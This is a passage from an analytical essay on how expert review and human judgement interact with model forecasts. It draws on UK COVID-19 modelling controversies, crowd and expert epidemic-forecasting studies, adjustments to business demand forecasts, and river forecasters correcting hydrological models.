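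A review also covers only the version the reviewers saw. In late 2020 McLean helped officials build a very simple epidemic model in Excel, so that policymakers could learn, for instance, how a week's delay might double hospital admissions. Academic modellers checked it, but the Treasury then changed the code and did not have it checked again. In January 2021 McLean complained that she had no confidence in the changes, because the Treasury had earlier missed very substantial flaws in a different model of its own.

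### The slides of 31 October 2020

On Saturday 31 October 2020 Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England, to begin on 5 November. After Whitty and Vallance presented charts, Johnson said that "no responsible PM can ignore the message of those figures", according to the transcript, *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020).

The corrected version of Vallance's charts, *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020), gives the source of each chart. Some of the charts had been reviewed much more than others.

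| Chart | Origin | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slide 3: winter scenarios for daily deaths, with one curve above 4,000 | Preliminary work by separate groups, week commencing 9 October | About three weeks old, and not a consensus |
| Slide 4: hospital admissions for six weeks ahead | SPI-M-O consensus projection, 28 October | Error in the interquartile range, later corrected |
| Slide 5: deaths for six weeks ahead | SPI-M-O consensus projection, 28 October | Error in the interquartile range, later corrected |
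| Hospital bed use | NHS calculation from SPI-M-O's projections | The slides note no correction |

Slide 3 caused most of the alarm. Four groups had modelled a winter in which neither policy nor behaviour changed, as a first step towards a new "reasonable worst case" for planning. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown at the Downing Street press conference*, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College explained that the work was meant to be pessimistic. The modelling assumed a reproduction number of 1.3 to 1.5 and almost no benefit from the regional tier restrictions that had begun in mid-October.

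Three days after the announcement, Vallance and Whitty answered MPs' questions in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Andrew Griffith MP pointed out that the highest curve, from Public Health England and Cambridge, peaked at almost double the next highest. It also implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the date of the hearing. Vallance recalled 138 deaths for the previous day, a Monday, when reported deaths are always low. Whitty put the general level in the mid-200s, about a quarter of what the curve implied.

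A reviewer could have caught this error by comparing the curves with the data so far. Vallance told the committee that two of the four curves roughly matched the data and two were too high. He would not call the outlier discredited, because it was a scenario for planning, but he agreed that "data trumps models".

The slide carried a warning in capital letters that these were scenarios, not predictions or forecasts, and Vallance had told viewers to concentrate on the six-week projections. He defended showing it, saying people should see what the modellers were looking at. Graham Stringer MP replied that most viewers would remember only 4,000 deaths a day. Jeremy Hunt MP added that the slide suggested two to four times as many deaths as in the first wave, while the next slide had admissions rising about 25% above it. Vallance answered that the charts covered different periods, and apologised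 if they were confusing. The warning was accurate, but it did little to offset the effect of stretching the vertical axis to fit the least plausible scenario.

The numerical mistake was in the interquartile ranges (50% prediction intervals) on the next two slides. The government corrected these ranges within about a week and added a note that the error did not affect the insights from the charts. City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reported that the original upper limit was as many as 1,500 deaths a day and the corrected one was 1,010 a day by 8 December. It also reported that the upper limits for both deaths and admissions had come down by a third. City AM gave the original figure for the United Kingdom, but the slides are for England.

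The newspaper also called the corrected 1,010 a worst case. If the range was well calibrated, the chance of more deaths than that was one in four. The official note was fair about whether the second wave would rival the first, but hospital planners using the upper limit would have wanted to know that it had changed by a third.

### A modelling error or a presentation error

The error with slide 3 was in its presentation. The models had produced what the teams asked for, and someone then used preliminary planning work to help explain a lockdown to the public. On slides 4 and 5, a range was calculated or plotted incorrectly. The government's note does not establish which, and it gives no sign that the transmission models were at fault.

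Apart from any errors, the projections were limited by a lag in the data. SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections and Scenarios* (2020), the document behind the two slides, warned that its data ended on 26 October and could not fully reflect changes in transmission over the previous two to three weeks. The tiers had begun on 14 October, so the projections missed much of their effect. The text on the two slides omitted this warning.

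Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pressed the point with figures from Liverpool, where positive tests had fallen by almost half. Whitty explained that the fall was mostly among young adults, who seldom need a hospital bed, while infections in older people were still rising. His answer shows how a specialist can add detail that a total count leaves out.

Ministers did not clear up the confusion. When Lord Lamont asked in the House of Lords about the chart with 4,000 deaths, the health minister Lord Bethell replied that it had contained "a presentational error", since corrected, and blamed the speed of the press conference (Hansard, 2020). But the correction on the official slides concerns the six-week projections, not the winter scenarios.

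Review failed at the last step, when charts were chosen and checked for the briefing. SPI-M-O had produced the six-week projections on Wednesday and SAGE had approved them on Thursday. The winter scenarios on slide 3 had never reached that stage, so whoever included them bypassed the consensus procedure. Nobody has shown whether the faulty ranges arose before or after sign-off, but everyone who checked the final charts missed them.

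McLean's experience suggests how this could happen. She presented at eight government press conferences in 2020, using slides from the Downing Street press office, and had varying amounts of time to examine them. She was not describing 31 October, when Vallance presented, but a scientist who receives a finished slide shortly before a broadcast can do little more than ask whether it looks right.

The bed chart had a different weakness, because it relied on SPI-M-O to vouch for the epidemic and on the NHS to vouch for the beds. It showed COVID-19 patients exceeding the spring peak around 20 November and exhausting even surge capacity around 4 December. This was the most persuasive claim of the evening, and Clark observed that a prime minister can hardly reject advice that hospitals will be overrun. Yet Vallance told Clark that the NHS had made the capacity forecast and that he had no insight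 into capacity himself.

The case for acting rested on observed data as well as the disputed slides. Whitty said that much of his own advice came from such data. England had 536 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 on 3 November. The number was doubling about every 11 days in September and every 16 or 17 days in October. Growth had slowed but was far from stopping, and officials could have seen the danger from those three figures alone.

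### The statistics regulator and the projections' record

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, intervened on 5 November with its *OSR statement regarding transparency of data related to COVID-19*. The regulator warned that late and incomplete information could confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics. It asked governments to publish their data sources alongside briefings, to publish a model's outputs, methods and main assumptions whenever they referred to it in public, and to release the data behind key decisions.

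In an accompanying article, *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, the Office for Statistics Regulation reported that the sources for the 31 October slides had appeared three days late and that the government had not shared the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst case that Johnson mentioned. The regulator did not rule on whether the projections were accurate. Vallance (2020) replied in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, accepting that timely publication mattered but explaining that delays sometimes occurred because his office did not own the data. Whitty (2020) told Clark that the government had published detailed data and projection models on 4 November, before Parliament debated the lockdown.

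Prompt publication would have let outsiders compare the highest winter curve with reported deaths that same evening. It would not have prevented the broadcast.

Vallance and Bethell both maintained that the six-week projections had closely matched events in October, and Medley later wrote that they had proved reliable. The evidence at the time was weaker than these statements suggest. SPI-M-O's explainer compares four October projections with later counts, but the oldest dates from 6 October, so by early November none had run for more than four of its six weeks. The charts also use a logarithmic scale, which makes an error of 50% look small. The lockdown then invalidated the assumption behind the later weeks of the newest projection.

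A proper evaluation came only in 2024, when Harrison Manley and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the projections, compared those from November 2021 to December 2022 with what happened. The combined projection fitted the data better than the individual models while the epidemic was growing or shrinking, and its intervals were widest around the peaks. These results support combining the models, but they are not evidence that the October 2020 projections, which the study did not cover, were reliable.

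### Omicron's severity

A year later, the danger was that the models' forecasts would be too high. The Omicron variant reached England in late November 2021, and in mid-December Omicron infections were doubling every two to three days. Modellers could see how fast it spread well before they could measure how ill it made people, because patients enter hospital a week or more after infection and the first cases were mostly in young people.

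On 11 December a team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published scenario projections which assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing. The projected death toll in England by the end of April ranged from roughly 25,000 to 75,000, depending on how far Omicron escaped immunity and how well boosters worked. A week later the government released a consensus statement in which SPI-M-O estimated that, without measures beyond those already in place, daily hospital admissions in England could peak at 3,000 to 10,000 and daily deaths at 600 to 6,000.

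There was already some evidence that this severity was too high. South African doctors had reported mostly mild illness since late November. On 14 December the insurer Discovery Health estimated that infected adults there were 29% less likely to enter hospital than in the country's first wave. But South Africans were younger on average than the English, and many had already had COVID-19, so reviewers had reason to doubt that the finding would apply to England.

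Stronger evidence that Omicron was less severe arrived within days of the consensus statement. Around 22 December, South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases estimated that people with Omicron had 80% lower odds of hospital admission than people infected with other variants at the same time. Imperial College estimated from English data that the risk of spending a night or more in hospital was 40% to 45% lower than with Delta. On 23 December, the UK Health Security Agency put the reduction in admissions at 50% to 70%. SAGE met that day and considered a new statement from SPI-M-O (2021) and modelling papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Modelling teams then also ran scenarios with lower severities.

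The government added no major restrictions in England. Daily admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 around the turn of the year, and daily deaths stayed below 300. Both were below the mid-December ranges. The scenarios had assumed no major new restrictions, so this was a fairer test than most, although many people had voluntarily cut their contacts before Christmas.

The agency's estimate accounts for much of the gap. Reducing the range of 3,000 to 10,000 admissions by 50% gives 1,500 to 5,000, and reducing it by 70% gives 900 to 3,000. The observed peak falls inside both ranges. The correction is rough, since the hospital count also included patients who had come in for something else and tested positive.

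The old assumption about severity mattered more for some decisions than for others. Whitty had explained to MPs in November 2020 that if deaths per infection halve, one more doubling of infections brings deaths back to where they were. Omicron infections doubled every two or three days, so halving the severity made little difference to how urgently officials needed to prepare. It made a large difference to whether the peak would overwhelm hospitals, because a wave that stops growing at the same number of infections will fill half as many beds.

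Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Medley on Twitter in December why the scenarios did not include a milder Omicron. Medley replied that the group generally modelled what officials requested, and asked what decision-makers would learn from such a scenario. Nelson and other critics took this as an admission that ministers saw only the outcomes that would justify restrictions.

In a later account of the modellers' side, Medley says that models need a question to answer. Officials wanted to know whether the existing measures might be too weak, and modelling a variant that needed no response seemed not to help them find out. He also argues that a good decision can have a poor outcome, so reviewers should judge the evidence by what was known at the time.

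The modellers' assumption about severity was defensible on 11 December, and they stated it openly, so a reader could discount it. But the critics were right about the choice of scenarios. Although a mild scenario calls for no action, it shows a minister how much of the danger comes from a single unknown. Without one, the bottom of the range looks like the best case. Peer challenge within SPI-M-O could not easily correct this, because several groups were answering the same question with the same assumption about severity.

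### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. It found that the response had been too little and too late. It also found that SAGE had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government had limited the advice's usefulness by failing to state clear objectives.

McLean said in evidence that she repeatedly asked the government for the highest number of daily infections it would tolerate, and never received one. The aim of keeping the reproduction number at or below one did not set a limit, because infections can be steady at 1,000 a day or at 50,000. With a limit, SPI-M-O could have told ministers how many days remained before infections would exceed it. McLean conceded that it may have been naive to expect politicians to name a figure. Planning improved in early 2021, when the government set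 out the stages for lifting restrictions and the modellers could test each one.

The Inquiry also used modelling to judge the government. It concluded that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, and that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened or prevented the one Johnson announced on 31 October.

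Medley argued in 2022 that science cannot determine whether the first lockdown came too late. He accepted that earlier restrictions of the same length would have prevented deaths in the first wave, but said that a smaller wave would have left more people susceptible and made later waves larger. The Inquiry's figure covers only the period to 1 July 2020, so it does not settle that objection. McLean, his co-chair, thought the country should certainly have locked down by 16 March, a week before it did.

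The Inquiry was more concerned that the government had been lucky with Omicron than that the modellers had been pessimistic. It concluded that the consequences would have been disastrous if the variant had been as severe as earlier ones or the vaccines less effective.

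## Experts against models in epidemic forecasting

England's modellers reviewed one another's work, so their record does not show how an expert's own judgement compares with a model's. Several research groups have asked people to forecast an epidemic alongside the models, before anyone knew the outcome, and then scored both. The people's combined forecasts for the next few weeks usually scored about as well as the models' forecasts, but the people were often overconfident.

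### Influenza curves drawn by hand

*A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) tested a website called Epicast during the American influenza seasons of 2014–15 and 2015–16. Each week, volunteers saw a curve of doctor visits for influenza-like illness so far that season, along with the curves of past seasons, and drew the rest by hand. They could do this for ten regions and for the whole country. The volunteers ranged from epidemiologists to laypeople. In the first season 48 took part, with an average of 16 a week, and in the second 23 took part, with an average of 12 a week. Epicast used the median of their drawings as its prediction.

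Each season, Epicast competed with two statistical systems that were serious contenders in the CDC's forecasting contests. One treated the new epidemic as a typical past one shifted in time and stretched in height. In forecasts one to four weeks ahead, Epicast was closer to the final figure than each rival more than half the time. Its predictions for one week ahead were within 10% of that figure just under half the time, and those for four weeks ahead about a quarter of the time. It jointly won the CDC's contest in both seasons.

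Epicast was weaker on the timing and height of the season's peak. On the logarithmic score, the statistical systems nearly always beat it. This may be because each volunteer drew a single curve and could not state their confidence, so Epicast had to treat disagreement between volunteers as uncertainty. Farrow and colleagues give the example of volunteers who all think there is a 60% chance that next week will look like this week. They all draw the same value, so the forecast appears almost certain, although each of them sees a 40% chance of something else. A health department that averages its reviewers' best guesses would have the same problem.

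Farrow and colleagues also believe that the coloured curves drew people's predictions towards a typical season. This is anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to the figure a person started from. It probably helps in an ordinary winter, but the researchers expect it to do harm in a very unusual season, especially a pandemic. The 2015–16 season, which peaked exceptionally late, fits this account. About ten weeks before the peak, Epicast was predicting a rise that had not begun, with errors of more than 50% in several regions.

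Farrow and colleagues recruited 12 experts to forecast chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus then spreading through the Americas, for which they had no past epidemic curves to show. The experts predicted total cases in 55 countries and territories. Fewer than a third of their predictions for one week ahead were within 10% of the published count, and more than half of those for ten weeks ahead were wrong by over 50%. The only comparison with other methods that the group reports is the experts' rank in a contest run by an American defence research agency, where they won none of the six prizes but finished in the top quarter of entries. Later papers nevertheless cite the study as a case in which people did worse than models.

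### COVID-19 cases and deaths

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked people for full probability forecasts of each country's weekly cases and deaths, up to four weeks ahead. For 21 weeks from October 2020, participants used a web page to set a median and a range for each forecast. Thirty-two people took part, about half of them self-described experts, but a typical combined forecast included only six people. The researchers used the weighted interval score to compare the combined human forecasts with an ensemble of the other models in the German and Polish Forecast Hub, which contained five models on average.

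For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's score was 11% lower (better) than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. The difference makes sense because a model can calculate the delay between cases and deaths better than people can judge it by eye, whereas cases depend more on what governments and the public do next. When German cases stopped rising in November, every method overshot, but the crowd adjusted fastest. Its members may have known about the new partial lockdown and the stricter rules on who could be tested, neither of which appears in a series of case counts.

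The crowd beat the models on cases despite being badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained only 55% of the case counts two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The crowd's ranges were noticeably narrower than the web page's default range, which was calculated from recent weekly changes. A department using such a crowd might therefore do best to adopt the crowd's central estimate and put a wider range around it, a correction Bosse and colleagues also suggest exploring.

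*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* repeated the experiment as a 13-week public tournament from May to August 2021, with a first prize of £100. Ninety people took part, 21 of whom described themselves as experts. The table gives the crowd's average weighted interval score divided by that of the model ensemble, for forecasts two weeks ahead. Values below 1 mean the crowd did better.

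| Crowd forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, 2020–21 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, 2021, scored on the counts | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| UK, 2021, scored on the logarithm of the counts | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In Britain, human forecasters did slightly worse than the models on cases and better on deaths, the reverse of the earlier result. Scoring the logarithm of the counts, which measures errors relative to the size of the epidemic, makes human forecasters and models almost equal, with the humans slightly ahead on cases.

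An invented example shows how the choice of scale can change which forecasts score better. In a quiet week with 20,000 cases, the crowd forecasts 18,000 and the models 10,000. In a peak week with 100,000 cases, the crowd forecasts 150,000 and the models 130,000. Measured in cases, the crowd's errors total 52,000 and the models' 40,000, so the models score better. On the logarithmic scale the crowd scores better, with a total error of 0.51 against 0.96, because the models forecast only half the true number in the quiet week. Much the same happened in the British study, where the models tended to forecast fewer cases than the people did. Errors in the number of cases probably matter more to a hospital close to its bed limit, while proportional errors probably matter more to an official who needs early warning of a new wave.

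During the tournament, the Delta variant was spreading, vaccination was continuing and cases were shifting towards younger people, so the share of cases that ended in death was changing quickly. The researchers hypothesise that people may have forecast deaths well because they allowed for this change sooner than some of the models did. If so, people would have an advantage when a new strain arrives. Deaths also rose steadily for most of the period, which made them fairly easy to predict.

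The study's comparison is also limited because the ensemble included the crowd's own forecasts, which would have made the two look more alike. The researchers themselves also supplied 22% of the human forecasts. Participants who worked in modelling or a related field set more realistic ranges for cases than the others did. Their 90% intervals contained 77% of outcomes, compared with 54% for the others. Yet the two groups' combined forecasts scored better than either group's alone.

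### Combining people with models

An agency can combine human and model forecasts. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) combined human forecasts from two public forecasting websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, with those of 46 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Between January and June 2021, they collected six forecasts of weekly national cases and six of weekly deaths, each two or three weeks ahead.

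Adding people's forecasts improved the case forecasts but did not clearly improve the death forecasts. The size of the improvement depended on how the researchers handled gaps, because 71% of the possible human forecasts were missing at the hub's deadline, compared with 34% of the model forecasts. The simplest combination gave equal weight to everyone who had answered every survey, and it lowered the average weighted interval score for cases by about 2,800. The best of the more elaborate methods, which filled in missing forecasts, lowered it by 8,624. The smaller figure is more believable, since the researchers tried five ways of filling gaps under each of two rules, on only six case forecasts. They call the work exploratory and note that cases and deaths were mostly falling at the time.

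McAndrew and colleagues suspect that people may not have used reported cases when they forecast deaths, since the questions did not suggest it. They recommend asking people about cases and using a model to estimate deaths from their answers. People can also supply information instead of a forecast. In *Crowdsourced Perceptions of Human Behavior to Improve Computational Forecasts*, a crowd estimated how well the public was following COVID-19 precautions. Adding these estimates to a model improved forecasts of American cases one to three weeks ahead.

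These results concern groups, so they don't support a lone reviewer's decision to override an ensemble, and many health departments would have one epidemiologist checking the forecast. In the study by McAndrew and colleagues, the combined human forecast was about as good as the combined model forecast, but individual people scored somewhat worse on average than individual models. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) found a similar advantage for groups in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*. Over 15 months, 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, and their combined forecast beat every individual's.

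Crowds of forecasters are hard to retain, however. Most participants in the German and Polish study and in the British one submitted forecasts only once. Only two people forecast in all 21 weeks of the German and Polish study, and both were among its authors. A department that wants a panel of human forecasters in an emergency would probably have to make forecasting part of people's jobs.

### The officials' survey of November 2024

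Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, studied the kind of people who would review a forecast in practice. On 20 November 2024, at a workshop of the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, they asked public health officials, epidemiologists and modellers two questions about the coming influenza season in Pennsylvania. The 114 respondents had brief background information and five minutes for each question. The researchers kept the time short because they wanted answers that drew more on experience than on a study of the data.

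They compared the answers with a very simple model, which placed a smooth hump over the value from each past season and added the humps together. The model had data from at most three past seasons, so its forecast was little more than a smoothed summary of recent history.

One question was about the probability that H3 viruses, rather than H1, would dominate the season. H3 made up 40% of Pennsylvania's influenza cases. Hoyt and colleagues report that the experts gave this outcome a probability of 0.25, while the model gave it 0.06. The experts gave a share below 20% a probability of 0.01, compared with the model's 0.38. On these figures, the experts' forecast was much better than the model's.

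But the comparison is flawed because the researchers treated the officials' stated chances that H3 would dominate as predictions of H3's share of cases. If every official had no idea which virus would dominate and answered 50%, the researchers' method would turn those answers into near certainty that between 50% and 60% of cases would be H3. The 0.25 apparently means that about a quarter of respondents gave H3 a 40% chance of dominating. That was a sensible answer, since H1 turned out to be more common, but it is not a forecast that 40% of cases would be H3. A fairer test would score each stated chance against the fact that H3 did not dominate.

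The other question asked for the highest number of influenza hospitalisations in any week, and 103 people answered it. The peak was 4,318, compared with 200, 1,299 and 933 in the three previous seasons. The experts gave the outcome a probability of 0.05 and the model 0.07. Even these low figures appear to cover any peak above 1,400, because the highest answer on the form was "1,401 or more". About 95% of the officials therefore expected a peak of no more than 1,400, less than a third of the true figure. Spreading the probability evenly over the form's eight answers would have given the correct one 0.125, more than either the experts or the model did.

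The officials' written reasons suggest why they missed it. One noted that "Prior flu seasons have peaks around 1K in January", and another saw a downward trend from about 1,200 to about 1,000. Both used the same short record as the model. A third admitted to being "heavily biased to the most recent season" but did not overcome that bias.

Other respondents mentioned information that the model lacked, including a poor match between the vaccine and the virus, falling vaccination rates and bird flu, and some expected a worse season than the last. But people who start from last year's peak and adjust upwards seldom go far enough. A season 50% worse than the previous one would have peaked at only 1,400, while the actual peak was 4.6 times as high. The form may have made this worse, since seven of its eight answers covered peaks of 1,400 or less, and anyone who expected 3,000 could not say so.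 The survey cannot separate the effect of the form from that of past seasons.

The experts did better at the low end. They assigned a probability of 0.03 to a peak of 200 or fewer, while the model assigned 0.21. Hoyt and colleagues call such a peak implausible, though one had occurred in 2021–22. One expert pointed out that COVID-19 had disrupted that season, which gave the experts reason to discount it. A model fitted only to the numbers could not adjust for the disruption.

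If the officials had reviewed the model's forecast, they would probably have removed its low values and changed little else. The resulting forecast would have been narrower and centred on about 1,000 admissions. A hospital planner might have trusted it more, but it would have given no better warning of 4,318 admissions.

The survey covered one state and one season, and a more sophisticated model might have performed differently. Not everyone at the workshop took part, so the respondents may have been the more confident forecasters. The survey also had no comparison group of laypeople, so it is impossible to tell how much the officials' professional experience contributed. It is better evidence of how experts reason under time pressure than of whether they are more accurate than models.

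Hoyt and colleagues would like a national system that collects experts' forecasts and the reasons for them, and uses a language model to identify which kinds of reasoning lead to good predictions. Such a system would need many seasons of data. With data from the winter of 2024–25 alone, it might discount forecasts from experts who mentioned past peaks, although past peaks are usually a reasonable starting point.

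### Changing a forecast that already exists

In most of these studies, people made their own forecasts. Correcting a model's forecast requires a somewhat different skill. An epidemiologist whose forecasts miss by 120 admissions on average could still improve those of a model that misses by 100, by changing only the occasional forecast that a laboratory's holiday closure had badly distorted. But someone who forecasts well alone may do worse after seeing the model's number if they anchor on it.

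In 2014, Chretien and colleagues pointed to weather forecasting, where meteorologists check statistically corrected model output for anomalies, and urged epidemic forecasters to develop a similar process. In 2022, Bosse and colleagues were still calling for research on what happens when people adjust a model's output. They thought a model's forecast might help people judge their uncertainty, and that people could correct a trend they knew to be spurious.

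Their British tournament included a version of this arrangement. Besides forecasting cases and deaths directly, participants could adjust a model's estimate of the effective reproduction number, and the software then calculated the resulting cases and deaths. For cases two weeks ahead, the adjusted forecasts were again roughly comparable to the ensemble, scoring 1.20 relative to it on the counts and 0.93 on the logarithmic scale. For deaths, they were about twice as bad as the ensemble on either scale, scoring 2.10 and 1.98.

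The software probably explains much of this failure. Participants could preview the cases their adjustment implied, but not the deaths. They also could not change the assumed share of cases ending in death, which the model estimated from the previous four weeks and then held constant. A participant who knew that vaccination was making infections less deadly had no way to build that into the model. Reviewers of an epidemic model should therefore be able to see every figure their change affects and to alter the assumption they doubt.

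The tournament still does not show whether the adjustments helped, because it compares the adjusted forecasts with the ensemble and with people's direct forecasts, but not with what the model would have predicted without adjustment. The closest evidence comparing forecasts before and after routine adjustments comes from business.

Companies that sell goods often have planners adjust computer forecasts of demand. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes a study of 240 American corporations in which only 11% used forecasting software, but 60% of those routinely adjusted its output. It also reports that algorithms usually forecast better than human judges, which casts doubt on the practice. However, planners may know about exceptional events that the software does not, and this is the official reason for their adjustments.

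Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined planners' changes to forecasts in supply-chain companies. Planners were much less likely to improve a forecast when they raised it than when they lowered it. They also moved it the wrong way more often, raising forecasts that were already too high. The researchers attribute this to a general bias towards optimism. In an earlier working paper, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) found that planners used news suggesting higher demand far less effectively than news suggesting lower demand.

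How far this applies to epidemics depends on why the planners erred. If they raised forecasts because they hoped for good sales, the equivalent mistake in a health department would be lowering a forecast of hospital admissions because staff hope for fewer patients. If they overreacted to news of a coming increase, reviewers of epidemic forecasts should also be wary of raising them. These explanations lead to opposite advice, so a department cannot simply assume that downward changes are safer.

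The 2017 Australian influenza season is a reason to be cautious about such a rule, because the forecast peaks were too low even after the modellers' large upward correction. The Pennsylvania officials also underestimated their season. Both seasons were unusually severe, however, and researchers are more likely to write about those than about winters in which an alarmed reviewer raised a forecast unnecessarily.

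Sales planners also work in different conditions from epidemiologists. They can often check a forecast against sales within weeks and try again, while an epidemiologist may see one major wave a year. Their own company decides some of the events they allow for, such as price promotions, but a health department does not decide when a new strain arrives. River forecasters are a closer comparison because they adjust machine guidance to allow for weather they cannot control. The method of the sales studies transfers better than their results. A health department that logs its overrides could apply it by scoring upward and downward changes separately.

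## Flood and hurricane forecasters who adjust machine guidance

American river forecasters change a model's inputs and settings every day, so they have far more practice at correcting a machine than most epidemiologists. A gauge also shows them within hours or days how high the river rose. Their forecasts were better than those of machine-learning models in a large comparison in California and Nevada, but it is less clear how much their corrections contributed.

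### A shift at the California Nevada River Forecast Center

The California Nevada River Forecast Center (CNRFC) is one of 13 river forecast centres in the National Weather Service. It issues daily forecasts for nearly 200 locations, according to *Novel Approaches to Improving Operational Flood and Water Supply Forecasting* (Lewis, Dixon and colleagues, 2024). CNRFC's *River Flood Forecasting* puts the number of traditional flood forecast points at nearly 100. The centre screens data from more than 2,500 rain gauges and 1,300 river gauges before the data enter the model.

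Each shift starts with preparing the weather inputs. Many of the region's rivers respond within 24 hours, so the centre has meteorologists who do only this. At most other centres, hydrologists share the job. CNRFC's *Hydrometeorological Forecasting* describes the meteorologists' routine. They take the national rainfall forecast from the Weather Prediction Center, another branch of the service, and adjust it for individual points. Software then spreads the point values over a grid, allowing for the usual pattern of rain in the mountains, and averages the grid for each river basin. The forecast covers six days in six-hour steps.

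The meteorologists also forecast the freezing level, which the model uses to calculate where rain turns to snow. In a hypothetical basin with 40% of its area below 5,000 feet and 80% below 7,000 feet, a rise in the snow line from 5,000 to 7,000 feet doubles the area that gets rain, and roughly doubles the water that can run straight into the river from the same storm. Upward-pointing radars measure the snow line at several places in California, so a forecaster can see during a storm whether the model's snow line is too low.

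A hydrologist then runs the Community Hydrologic Prediction System, a set of linked models of snow, soil and river flow. The centre divides its territory into 11 areas so that several people can work at once. At each forecast point, the hydrologist compares the simulated river with gauge readings from the past several days or weeks, then looks at the projection for the next five to ten days. If the simulation and the readings disagree, the hydrologist has to work out why before changing anything.

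If the river rose more than the model predicted after the last storm, the soil may be wetter than the model assumes. The hydrologist can raise the soil moisture in the model so that more of the next storm's rain runs off. If the flood arrived earlier than predicted, the hydrologist can shift the unit hydrograph, a curve that describes how the runoff from a burst of rain passes the gauge over time. The data may also be wrong. If a blocked rain gauge reports nothing while its neighbours report two inches, the model's soil will be too dry, and the remedy is to delete the reading rather than change the soil moisture. Older National Weather Service training goals for forecasters included recognising bad data and weather that breaks the model's assumptions.

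These corrections can affect forecasts made after the forecaster's shift ends. The National Weather Service (2008) explained in a manual for its earlier software that the effects of even a temporary change became permanent if the forecaster saved the model's state for a later date. A saved correction to Monday's soil moisture would therefore carry over into Tuesday's forecast, whether the correction was good or bad.

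The National Weather Service's *River Forecast Center Operations* (2021) makes the senior hydrologist on shift responsible for the accuracy and timeliness of the forecasts. The California Nevada River Forecast Center issues them at least twice a day in the winter flood season and more often when rivers are high. River forecast centres normally have staff on duty 16 hours a day, and up to 24 when moderate or worse flooding has begun or seems likely.

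The forecast next goes to a local weather office, which decides on warnings. The hydrologist is supposed to explain the reason for a significant change, such as a higher rainfall forecast. If the discussion leads to new figures, the centre replaces the old ones in the database that its partners use. In California, state Department of Water Resources staff work with federal forecasters on flood forecasts, so emergency managers receive one message from both.

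That message can still mislead because a river forecast includes predicted rain for only a set number of hours. The service has found that partners and the public may assume the forecast covers an entire approaching storm, and it instructs centres to consider more hours of rain when moderate or worse flooding is likely. The standard forecast is also a single line, with no prediction interval. CNRFC produces probabilities separately by running its models many times from the same starting conditions.

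By the time an emergency manager sees the river forecast, a national forecaster, a regional meteorologist, a hydrologist and a local weather office may all have changed it. Each can catch the others' mistakes, but they can also correct the same fault twice. If a meteorologist raises the rainfall by 20% and a hydrologist who doesn't know this adds another 20%, the river model receives 44% more rain than originally forecast. Software can also duplicate a forecaster's correction. In 2019, one group of American river forecasters reported leaving an automatic correction out of its short-term forecasts because it could conflict with their manual ones.

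### In the loop and over the loop

CNRFC's hydrologists are in the loop, since they work on the model at every forecast point. *Techniques to evaluate the modifier process of National Weather Service flood forecasts* (Zhu, Wasti and colleagues, 2021) summarises an earlier survey that sorted 19 flood forecasting systems by how much people intervene. Passive systems run without human adjustment. In observant systems, such as the European Flood Awareness System, people mostly leave the model alone but may adjust its output when they prepare a public forecast. In engaged systems, such as the National Weather Service's, people often adjust the model itself.

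The main reason to move over the loop is to save time. If a hydrologist needed five minutes for each of 200 locations (an invented figure), two rounds a day would take 33 hours. If software selected one location in ten for the hydrologist to review, both rounds would take just over three hours.

River forecasting suits such a screen in one respect, because comparing a model's output with the latest gauge reading quickly shows when the model has begun to drift. But the screen would not show that tonight's snow line will be 2,000 feet higher than predicted, since no gauge has yet measured the effect, so someone has to be following the storm to catch the error. A forecaster who had spent the winter approving automatic forecasts might also be slower to find the cause when one went wrong.

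### Forecasters against machine learning

*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning models with the forecasts that CNRFC had issued. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, the comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022 and forecasts from 1 to 96 hours ahead.

The researchers gave the machine-learning models a large advantage by supplying data on the rainfall that later fell. CNRFC's staff had to use weather forecasts, which were biased. CNRFC's forecasts were still better overall for both river flow and flood alerts. Eos reports that they were also generally better for flood peaks, and that their advantage was greatest at long lead times. The machine-learning models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly as lead time increased.

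The exception at short lead times arises because the best guide to a river's level an hour ahead is usually its present level and how fast it is rising. A program can use both without analysing the storm. The level four days ahead depends on rain yet to fall, on snow, and on what upstream dam operators decide to do.

Tran and colleagues attribute the result to the forecasters' expertise, which they call irreplaceable. According to Eos, forecasters can recognise a model's errors and allow for poor data. Both explanations are plausible, but the study compared machine learning with a whole forecasting system of a physical model and the people who run it. It did not compare the physical model with and without the forecasters.

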